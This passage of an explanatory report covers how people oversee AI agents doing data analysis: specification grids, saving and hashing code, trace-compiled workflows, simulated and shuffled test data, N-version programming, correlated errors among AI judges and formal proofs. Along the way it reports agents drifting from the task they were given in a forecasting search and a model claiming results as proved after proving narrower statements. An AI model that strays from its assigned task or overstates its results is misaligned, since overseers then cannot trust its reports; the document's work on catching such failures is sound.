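It therefore makes sense to combine the approaches, using runs from several models to list the options and a grid to test them systematically. Gao and Xiao also recommend pooling options from several models. A statistician who has not seen any estimates should approve the options and, above all, the significance test. The agents can produce arguments for different tests, but someone has to be responsible for choosing one, because the choice can move the survival rate from zero to 78%.

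### Why a low survival rate may not mean a fragile result

The survival rate gives every specification equal weight, even if some are much better than others or nearly identical. Suppose a claim holds with one measure of the outcome and fails with another. Its survival rate is 50%. If the agent adds two slight variations of the failing measure and the claim fails with those too, the rate drops to 25%, although we have learned nothing new about the claim. Reporting the survival rate separately for each option makes this easy to see. Steegen et al. did not set a threshold for calling a result robust, and expected readers to argue about which options were better.

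Poor options can also fill a grid and hide a real effect, as *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) discusses. Removing them is difficult because analysts' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis, as *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) notes. In the finance research, at least, questionable options were not the main cause of the low figures. When the researchers kept only specifications whose varied options were all rated valid, the average share that held was 23%, compared with 24% for all specifications of the same papers. However, the same agent rated all the options for a given paper, so this check would miss any poor option that it wrongly accepted.

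A low rate may also come from a stricter significance test or from too little data. Among the reproduced finance claims, 19% failed under the paper's own specification, mainly because the grid used a different test from the paper's. A harmless change that removes a few rows can also push a result with a p-value of 0.04 over the threshold. An overseer can first apply the grid's test to the original specification. If the result already fails, the alternative methods did not cause the failure. The sizes of the estimates can also help distinguish a paper like C, where the effect stays about the same, from a paper like E, where it usually reverses.

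Finally, the list of options may vary from run to run. Gao and Xiao matched 334 options across the two models' lists, and the models gave 66% of them the same validity rating. The models agreed on 74% of the options for how to estimate the effect but only 60% of those for what to measure and whom to include. Each model assessed each paper once, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models and how much would appear if either model repeated the task. An overseer should therefore have fresh agents list and rate the options at least twice. If an option appears on only one list or receives conflicting ratings, a person who knows the subject should decide whether it belongs in the grid before the script runs.

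## Saving the procedure so that it can be rerun

Suppose the retail manager has chosen a method and wants the same comparison every month. If she asks the agent again, it will write new code, and she won't know whether a different answer comes from the shops or from the code. She can avoid this by pinning the procedure, which means saving the code with its data, software and settings so that she can rerun it later instead of having the agent write it again.

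### What each kind of pinning leaves free

Pinning only part of the procedure leaves room for the answer to change:

| Pinned item | What can still change |
|---|---|
| Request | The code, including every choice that the request leaves open |
| Model version | The code, and access to the model if the provider withdraws it |
| Temperature and random seed | The model's token scores, which can depend on the server's load and cache |
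| Written analysis plan | Details too small for the plan, and steps where the agent departs from it |
| Data snapshot | The whole method |
| Software environment | The data and the code |
| Code | The data it reads and the behavior of the software libraries it uses |

The request, model version, settings and plan influence the program, but the agent writes it anew on each run. Batch-invariant computation and similar fixes can make a model produce identical text, but only from identical input. Because an agent reads the data as it works, even a deterministic model could write different code when given next month's figures.

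The code, data and software environment together determine the result, as long as the code sets a seed for any random numbers and fetches nothing from outside. If the data come from a live database, someone may add or correct records between runs. A software update can also change what a line of code does. In 2019, version 3.6.0 of the statistics language R changed how its sample function picks items, so a script with the same seed can select different rows in older and newer versions. Saving the exact software versions along with the code prevents this.

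*FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) measured how much saved instructions and saved code each help on 120 office analytics tasks, such as checking whether the number of engaged users was more than 10% below its level on a given date and, if so, drawing a chart. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each task three times from the request alone and three times with written instructions that another model had derived from a successful run. The researchers also turned the same successful run into a program that called the model only at fixed points.

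| | Request alone | Written instructions | Saved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89% | 97% | 100% |
| Same outcome as the first run | 82% | 99% | 100% |
| Same tool calls as the first run | 72% | 97% | 100% |

In the table, written instructions do almost as well as code, but they worked much less well for longer requests. When one request combined ten tasks, the agent with written instructions repeated the outcome of its first run only 10% of the time, apparently because it mixed up the instructions for different tasks. The saved programs still gave the same outcome every time. There were only ten of these long requests, but a real data analysis also has many steps, so its results may vary more under a written plan than the table suggests.

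### Programs that a model writes once

Several systems use this approach for routine office work. A model writes a program once, and ordinary software runs it for every later case. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a system from XY.AI Labs, a company where several of them work. A person writes a specification of the task, and the system selects a tested template that already handles things like database connections and retries. The model only fills in short functions of 20 to 50 lines.

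The program must then pass four stages of validation:

1. For security, scanning tools look for dangerous code, such as code that would let an outsider run database commands.
2. For syntax, other tools check that the code is well formed and uses the right types of values.
3. For execution, the system runs the program on test inputs in an isolated environment.
4. For accuracy, the system compares the outputs with known correct answers.

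If the program fails a stage, the model writes it again with the error message as a guide.

Trooskens and colleagues tested the system on 400 tasks that required choosing the right software function and filling in its inputs. It produced correct programs for 384 of them (96%). The other 16 programs ran without errors but returned wrong values, and the accuracy stage caught them all. The saved programs always returned the same output for the same input, while Claude Opus 4.5, called again each time at temperature zero, did so 95% of the time.

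Generating a program took 9,600 tokens and running it took none, while each call to the live model took 552. The program therefore saves tokens after about 17 uses (9,600/552). This calculation leaves out the time people spend writing the specification and the correct answers.

The accuracy stage is the hardest to apply to an open question, because nobody knows the correct answer. The retail chain's two programs, which report +1.00 and −1.00, could both pass the other three stages.

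Some tasks also include steps that fixed code handles badly. On a set of 5,680 invoices, fixed text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly, compared with 80.0% for a program that used a model to read each field. Such a program always follows the same steps, but the model's answers can vary. In a health insurance example, a model extracts a patient's diagnosis and test results from a doctor's notes, and fixed rules then decide on coverage. The program sends an impossible blood sugar value to a person for review, but it would accept a wrong value that looks plausible.

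### Workflows compiled from successful runs

A trace compiler turns records of successful runs into a mostly fixed workflow. Two such systems, from August and November 2026, used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps with automatic tests of whether a task ended correctly.

The August system removes retries and documentation lookups from the records. It fixes the order of two steps only when the later one uses a value that must have come from the earlier one (El Yadouni and Li, 2026, *TraceCompiler*). In three recorded runs, an agent made 34 calls in total to request money through a payment app, while the compiled workflow needed 11.

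To test the workflow on new cases, El Yadouni and Li left out one run at a time and allowed only the methods that appeared in the other two. The workflow passed 15 of 21 tests. All six failures came from one case, in which the recipient was in the phone's contacts but not in the payment app's friend list. The other two runs had not used the contacts, so the workflow stopped without requesting any money. The researchers wrote some of the code for this test by hand, so the result partly reflects their own work.

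The system also refused to compile a playlist task because the records did not show whether the agent had added or removed songs. Refusing is sensible when a wrong guess would alter someone's music library, but the paper does not report how often the system refuses.

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) built the November system, described in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*. Their workflows use code for every step that needs no judgment. If a step requires a decision, a model usually picks from a list of options. It can also write free text, but that text never determines which step comes next. For example, a workflow that moves a phone alarm might ask a model whether the user means the wake-up alarm or the bedtime alarm, then change the time with code.

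The workflows completed all 30 test cases across three tasks, while the original agent completed 29. The median workflow run took 0.6 seconds, compared with 46 for the agent, and cost 98 times less. The test cases used new data, but their instructions had all appeared in the recorded runs, so the results do not show how the workflows would handle a new kind of request.

Recording the runs and compiling them into a workflow cost only 6 to 13 cents per task. Recovering that cost took 31 to 50 uses, or roughly three to four years for a monthly report. The savings therefore hardly matter for most data analyses, and the main reason to save the code is to get repeatable results.

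Workflows compiled from a single run were much less reliable, completing only 4 of 10 alarm cases and 2 of 10 cases of a task to remove songs by release year. The compiler had treated details of the one run, such as which alarm to move, as part of the procedure. When it had three runs to compare, its workflows completed every case in both tasks.

The compiler is also an agent, so compiling the same records again can give a different workflow. Three attempts at one task produced workflows with 20, 15 and 19 steps, though all three completed every test case. Anyone who wants repeatable results therefore has to save the compiled workflow itself.

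### Fixed steps written by experts

Experts can also write the workflow themselves. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Alibaba in which experts specify the steps in code, sometimes with a model's help. When the workflow runs, a model handles limited tasks within those steps, such as interpreting an error log, but never decides which step comes next.

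On a travel-planning benchmark, 35.56% of the system's plans met every requirement, compared with 18.00% for the best competing system using the same model. Qiu and colleagues also report 11 violations of common-sense rules, such as the rule against visiting the same restaurant twice, compared with 275 for the competitor. The figure of 11 is hard to believe because, according to the same paper, only 54.44% of the plans satisfied all of these rules, which would mean more than 450 flawed plans out of 1,000.

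The basic idea is still sound. A program that removes each restaurant from the list after a visit cannot choose it again, while a model instructed not to repeat restaurants can still do so, just as Keane's agents sometimes departed from the research team's plan.

None of these systems was designed for open-ended statistical inference. Their tests measured whether a program called the right function, left an app in the right state or produced a valid travel plan. The analytics tasks in *FlashScript* come closest, but each has a correct answer. Qiu et al. and Trooskens et al. both recommend ordinary agents for problems whose steps can't be specified in advance. An overseer can combine the two approaches by using agents to explore the question, then saving the code once people have settled the important choices.

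### One search with three different results

Saving just one step of an analysis can also help. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), a June post on Anthropic's website, gives an example from virology. Researchers often begin by downloading genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database. Some search filters work only on the database's website, so a program has to combine several data services to get the same results.

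Luebbert's team tested agents on 120 searches for which people had verified the correct number of records. One search was for Ebola sequences from human patients in Africa during the first half of 2014, with limits on length and quality. The correct number was 266. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, received the same request three times and returned 106, 15 and 5 records.

These differences affected the next step, in which the team used the sequences to estimate when the outbreak began. The complete set gave an estimate of January 2014. The set of 106, which had no sequences from Guinea, gave April, which could easily have seemed believable. One of the other sets gave 1922.

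The team then built *gget virus*, a fixed program that combines the data services, downloads large results in batches and logs how it applied each filter. Without it, the agents' average accuracy had ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. With it, every agent exceeded 90%, and the best, GPT-5.5, reached 99.7%. Most of the variation between runs also disappeared. Some errors remained, perhaps because an agent still has to translate the request into the right filters.

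The same team built both the test and the tool, so an independent test would be useful. But the result is plausible, because this task has a correct answer and most of the failures were technical, such as stopping partway through a long download. Using a fixed tool would not settle whether the hospital should count waiting time from referral or from booking.

The same search can return different records when the database changes. For SARS-CoV-2 and influenza A, scverse's *gget virus* uses data packages that NCBI prepares in advance, according to its documentation, so its results may also depend on when NCBI last updated those packages. Anyone who needs to repeat an old analysis exactly should save the downloaded records as well as the search.

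Luebbert expects that agents may soon manage such searches without help. She still sees a case for fixed tools, because an agent that works out the search again each time may be slow, expensive and hard to audit.

### How an outsider can verify a freeze

A sender may claim to have frozen the code before seeing the results. An outsider can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard program computes from a file's contents. Even a tiny change to the file changes the hash completely. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

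Before running the analysis, the sender computes hashes of the code, the data and the list of software versions, and gives the hashes to the overseer. The files can stay private until the sender hands them over. The overseer then computes the hashes again. If the new hashes match the original ones, the files have not changed since the overseer received the originals.

In version control software such as Git, each saved version, or commit, has a hash that depends on its files and on the previous commit, so altering an old version changes the hash of every later one. But the owner of a project can rewrite its whole history and set any dates, so the history is convincing only if someone else kept a copy of a hash at the time.

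A public archive can serve this purpose. For example, the archive record for *Benchmarking Bioinformatic Virus Identification Tools Using Real-World Metagenomic Data across Biomes* (2024) shows a publication date, a version number and a hash for every file. The hashes use MD5, an older method that reveals accidental damage. SHA-256 is a better choice because a dishonest sender can create two different files with the same MD5 hash, which makes MD5 less useful against fraud.

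El Yadouni and Li acknowledge that without such records, readers have to take their word for part of the procedure. They say they froze their compiler's instructions before producing their results, but that version had no version number or audit log, so they call the freeze "our testimony, not a checkable property of that release". They also did not record which version of the language model they used.

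They can no longer reproduce one of their tables because they lost the version of the data behind it. According to the table, their method sorted recorded conversations into 50 groups, and 93% of the conversations were in a group dominated by conversations on the same subject. The closest they can now get is 12 groups and 55%. García-Carrasco and colleagues, by contrast, put their recorded runs, compiled workflows and test results in a public archive, so outsiders can check most of their figures.

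A hash cannot show how many other versions the sender tried first, so if the data already exist, the overseer also needs some assurance that the sender has not analyzed them. A hash also cannot show whether the code is correct.

To check how an agent arrived at its code, an overseer needs a record of the run. *Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves every model call, tool call and file change in a history similar to Git's. It can restore the agent and its files exactly as they were at any earlier point, and the model then writes new output from there. An overseer could return to the moment before the agent dealt with shop D, start ten new runs and count how many leave the shop out.

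### What a saved program can hide

Saving a program also saves the choices made in the first run, including the bad ones. In one task that Sabouri and colleagues studied, the agent was supposed to compare percentage growth but compared totals instead. Both methods happened to give the same answer, so the automatic grader accepted the run, and the shortcut became part of the written instructions. Agents that followed those instructions got 67% of such tasks right, compared with 87% for agents without them. The model that wrote the saved program corrected the shortcut, but only after the researchers asked it to plan before writing code.

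Even a reasonable choice can produce misleading results once the data change. Suppose the retail manager saves the program that leaves out shops with missing sales. The next month, shop D's till works again and records sales of 4. All eight shops, including D, sold exactly the same amounts the month before. The program now includes shop D, so the new-layout average falls from 12 to 10 and the result changes from +1.00 to −1.00, although no shop's sales changed.

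A change in the data's format can be worse, because a saved program may keep running and return wrong numbers. For example, if the immigration survey changed its code for a missing income, a program that removes only the old code, 999,996, would treat the new one as a real income. An agent that looked at the data again might notice. El Yadouni and Li warn that their workflows could similarly miss a change in how an app works, because the workflows no longer look up the documentation. A saved program should check the column names, codes, units and number of missing values before calculating anything, and stop if any differ from the expected values.

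Rerunning a program can also make an arbitrary answer look settled, because a hundred reruns of the manager's program on the same data would all give +1.00. If an important choice remains open, it is safer to save a program for each option and report all the results. The hospital could save one program that counts from referral and one that counts from booking, and run both every month.

### When to write new code

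Good reasons to replace a saved program include a change in the question, an error in the code, and new data containing a case that the code does not handle. An unwelcome result is not a good reason, and writing down the acceptable reasons in advance makes it harder to use one as an excuse for discarding such a result. If only one choice needs to change, editing that part of the code is better than asking an agent for a new program, which could change many other choices too.

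A new model does not automatically justify new code. The overseer can give the question to a few fresh agents from time to time and compare their choices with those in the saved program. If several of them make a different choice, a person can decide whether it is better.

The record of a change should include the hashes of both versions, the lines that differ, the reason for the change and the name of the person who approved it. The overseer should write down the reason before running the new version, then run both versions on the old data and the new data.

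Suppose the manager sees the problem with shop D and switches to comparing how much sales have changed since the month before the new layout. Both versions leave out shops with missing sales:

| | First month (shop D missing) | Second month (shop D reports 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Old program: compare the month's sales | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| New program: compare the change since before the new layout | +0.17 | 0.00 |

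If she published only the old program's first result and the new program's second result, the effect of the layout would appear to fall from +1.00 to 0.00. The first column shows that changing the program accounts for 0.83 of this fall. The remaining 0.17 comes from including shop D.

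## Verifying that the saved code is correct

A saved program that contains an error will return the same wrong answer every time it runs. Reading the code catches some errors, but others look harmless. An overseer can also test the program, starting with made-up data that takes minutes to prepare. A mathematical proof is the strongest check, but it takes far more work.

### Simulated data with a known answer

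The accuracy stage in Trooskens and colleagues' system requires known correct answers, which an open question doesn't have. A tester can instead simulate data with an effect of a chosen size and check whether the program finds it.

The manager of the retail chain can copy last month's sales into this month's column and add 1 for each shop with the new layout. Since nothing else has changed, the right answer is +1.00. She runs both versions of her program on the complete file, and again with shop D's figure for this month deleted:

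| | All eight shops | Shop D missing |
|---|---|---|
| Old program: compare the month's sales | 0.00 | +1.83 |
| New program: compare the change since before the new layout | +1.00 | +1.00 |

The new program passes, but the old one is wrong both times because it counts existing differences in shop size as part of the layout's effect.

Physicists depend heavily on tests like this. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) describes how simulations let physicists try out a whole analysis under known conditions before they use real measurements, and warns that an unrealistic simulation can bias everything that follows. The manager's test has this weakness, because she assumed that without the new layout every shop would have sold the same as last month. If the new-layout shops were already growing faster than the others, her new program would wrongly count that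 extra growth as an effect of the layout, and this test would not reveal the error.

### Shuffled data with no effect

The shuffling used in the joint test for specification curves can also check a single program. The tester randomly reassigns the treatment many times and counts how often the program reports a significant effect. At a 5% significance threshold, a correct program should do so in about 50 of 1,000 shuffles.

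In an invented example, a lottery gives 200 of 400 applicants a place on a training scheme, and an agent writes a script to estimate the effect on monthly wages. The script looks up each person's region in a second table, which has one row per person for each of four quarters. Joining the tables turns every person into four identical rows, so the script analyzes 1,600 rows as if they were 1,600 people. It runs without an error message and reports that training raised wages by 60 euros, with a standard error of 25 and a p-value of 0.016.

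If wages have a standard deviation of 500 euros, the correct standard error is 500 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or 50. The script uses 800 in place of 200 and gets 25. With the correct standard error, the p-value is 0.23, so the evidence for an effect is weak.

Testing the script on a single simulated dataset might not expose this mistake, because having each person in the data four times leaves the averages unchanged, so the script would still recover the right effect. The tester would have to simulate many datasets and check how often the 95% confidence interval contains the true effect, which for this script would be only about 67% of the time.

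The shuffled data make the mistake easy to detect. The script labels any difference above 1.96 × 25 = 49 euros significant, but the true standard error is 50, so chance alone produces a difference that large 33% of the time. About 330 of the 1,000 shuffles would therefore give a significant result, and even 100 shuffles would be enough to notice the problem.

The tester has to shuffle the original list of people before the script joins the tables. Shuffling the 1,600 joined rows would put copies of the same person in different groups, and the share of significant results would fall back to about 5%. The shuffle also has to match how the treatment was assigned, so a test of a state law has to shuffle whole states, not individual firms. Agents can get this wrong, as one did in Gao and Xiao's assessment of published papers, so a person should check the shuffling code.

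A program that never finds any effect would also pass this test, which is a good reason to use simulated data as well.

### Changes with a predictable result

A tester can also change the data in a way that should have an obvious consequence. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It doesn't require knowing the right answer, only how the answer should change. For the training scheme, the tests might be:

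| Change to the data | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Put the rows in a different order | No change |
| Convert wages from euros to cents | Estimate and standard error 100 times as large, same p-value |
| Swap the trained and untrained groups | Estimate changes sign |
| Add 10 euros to every trained person's wage | Estimate rises by 10 |
| Add a fifth quarter to the table of regions | No change |

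The script fails the last test because its standard error drops from 25 to 22.4, even though the study has no more people than before. Reordering the rows could have caught some of the scripts in Cui and Alexander's study, because their results depended on how they broke ties.

Passing these tests is fairly weak evidence that a program is correct. The manager's old program would pass similar tests even though it makes the wrong comparison, because adding 1 to the sales of every new-layout shop raises its result by exactly 1.

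### A second program from the same description

An overseer who wants a stronger check can have another person or agent write a second program from the same written description, without seeing the first. If the results differ, one of the programs is wrong or the description is ambiguous. If the results match, both programs could still contain the same mistake.

Engineers have long used this idea in safety-critical software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's answer. This works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether they do. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening object. The researchers ran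 the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
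| Cases where two or more should fail, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Cases where two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

Even the least reliable of the students' programs was right more than 99% of the time. But about half of the faults involved at least two programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the programs' arithmetic had limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not think the written description caused these faults.

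The agents' most common mistake was also geometric. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the programming language did not prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same cases.

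A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 came from one very bad program, which the other two could outvote. But when two of the three shared the circle mistake, the vote was wrong too.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models, several of them old or small. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as maximum-size inputs, so an overseer should test those directly.

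It is unclear whether better models will make a second program more informative. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. A program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, which may explain why the two findings differ.

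### How much a second agent helps

A second agent can also judge the first one's work instead of redoing it, but AI judges share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that high-accuracy judges were even less independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

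Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers are both wrong. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two agents each write a faulty program 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3, which is between the averages in the two studies of judges (0.21 and 0.39). Both programs are then faulty 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7% of the time, compared with 1% if the errors were independent. Even fewer errors may go undetected, because two faulty programs often return different numbers. A second agent would catch most errors in this example, as long as someone investigates every disagreement.

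The formula shows that the second agent's accuracy matters as well as its independence. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with classifiers that read each model's internal activity to judge whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. An overseer should therefore not choose a weaker model just because it comes from another company.

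Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples. For a data analysis, these examples can be simulated datasets, since the tester knows the right answers and can see whether both programs get the same ones wrong. This would be especially useful for mistakes at boundaries, like the one most of Keane's agents made when they wrote their own plans.

### Testing the result of a search on later data

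If an agent tries hundreds of programs and keeps the one with the best score, that program may have no bugs and still have scored best because of chance features of the data. The obvious check is to score it on data the agent did not have during the search.

In the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) did this for forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The task was to combine the predictions of 23 professional forecasters into one forecast with the smallest possible error. A simple average of such predictions is known to be hard to beat.

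Shin allowed Claude Code to edit a single script. A separate, fixed program ran each version, gave it only the data available at the time of each forecast, and calculated its error on outcomes up to 2016. A log recorded every attempt, including the failures. Three searches made 661 attempts in total. Only after they ended did Shin collect the data for 2017 to 2025 and score the final programs on them. The table gives each method's error relative to the simple average, so a figure below 1 is an improvement:

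| | Up to 2016 | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best averaging method from an earlier study | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Search 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Search 2 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Search 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 1.17 |

All three searches beat the existing methods on the original data, but only two did so on the later data. Search 3 looked better than search 1 before 2017, so an overseer with only the original scores would have ranked those two in the wrong order. Search 2 remained the best, although its advantage over the simple average shrank from 49% to 19%. With only 36 quarters of later data, none of these improvements was statistically significant.

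The log helps explain the results. Shin had asked the agent to tune an existing method without combining it with others, but the instructions also encouraged more radical ideas if progress stalled. The agent increasingly departed from the original task. An earlier version of the paper attributes most of search 2's later gain to a correction for recent bias in the forecasts. According to Shin, search 3 had added a blend of methods that improved its score on the original data but made its later forecasts worse.

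Later data are an imperfect test. Shin acknowledges that the model may have learned something about the economy after 2016 from its training data. The overseer can also use the later data only once, because going back to the agent after a bad score makes the data part of the search. This approach suits forecasts, which people can eventually compare with what happened. The manager will never observe what her new-layout shops would have sold with the old layout, so she cannot use later sales to score her program in the same way.

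### What a proof covers

Tests cover only the cases that someone tries. Formal verification uses a proof to cover every permitted input, and it has three parts:

1. A specification states exactly what the program must do.
2. A proof shows, step by step, that the code does it.
3. A small checking program confirms that every step is valid.

The specification for the manager's new program could require it to calculate the average change in sales among new-layout shops minus the average change among old-layout shops, counting only shops with figures for both months. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the model makes things up.

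Verifying existing software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site OpenNET, the proofs totaled about 180 million lines, and the work found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

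EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 of these tests, for inputs under 64 MB and a modeled processor and operating system. They rule out crashes and memory errors, which is valuable for security but provides little evidence that a program returns the right number. The training script, for example, never crashes either. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. That is closer to what an overseer wants, but a new question about data has no published standard, so somebody has to write the specification.

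*Why3-py* (Tanaka and Kawamoto, 2026) applies formal verification to statistical code in Python. The analyst adds comments that state what each method assumes and what its result means, and the tool tries to prove that the code uses the method correctly. In one example, a program uses Fisher's method to combine p-values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from three studies of whether a medicine is harmful. The program runs normally and gives a combined p-value of about 0.115, but the proof fails because the analyst has not stated that the studies are free from publication bias. If journals tend to publish only studies that find harm, the combined p-value is misleading.

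Once the analyst adds that statement, the tool accepts it without checking whether it is true. The tool also assumes that the statistical libraries work as described, and it cannot handle some of Python's more flexible features, which may rule out a lot of ordinary data-cleaning code. Its main benefit is a complete list of assumptions for the overseer to question. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) describes the same benefit in proofs of statistical theorems, where a proof checker rejects vague phrases such as "under regularity conditions".

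A valid proof can also prove the wrong statement. She and Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, describe software that uses AI agents to check the proofs in statistics papers. When they gave the papers to the same language model without the software, it reported some results as proved after proving only a narrower statement than the paper's. The software guards against this by comparing each formal statement with the paper before an agent tries to prove it. It also saves a fingerprint of the statement so that any later change can be detected.

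Simpler tests are still needed alongside formal methods. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) checked thousands of C++ programs written by people and by three older AI models. One tool monitored the programs for errors while they ran on test inputs. Another, a bounded model checker, searched for errors on all possible inputs but followed loops for only a limited number of iterations. The model checker missed 537 of the 657 programs that the first tool flagged, partly because it could not reach a verdict on many programs.

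Even a complete proof would not settle the hospital's question about waiting times. An agent could prove that one program correctly measures the wait from referral and that another correctly measures it from booking, and the two programs would still give opposite answers.
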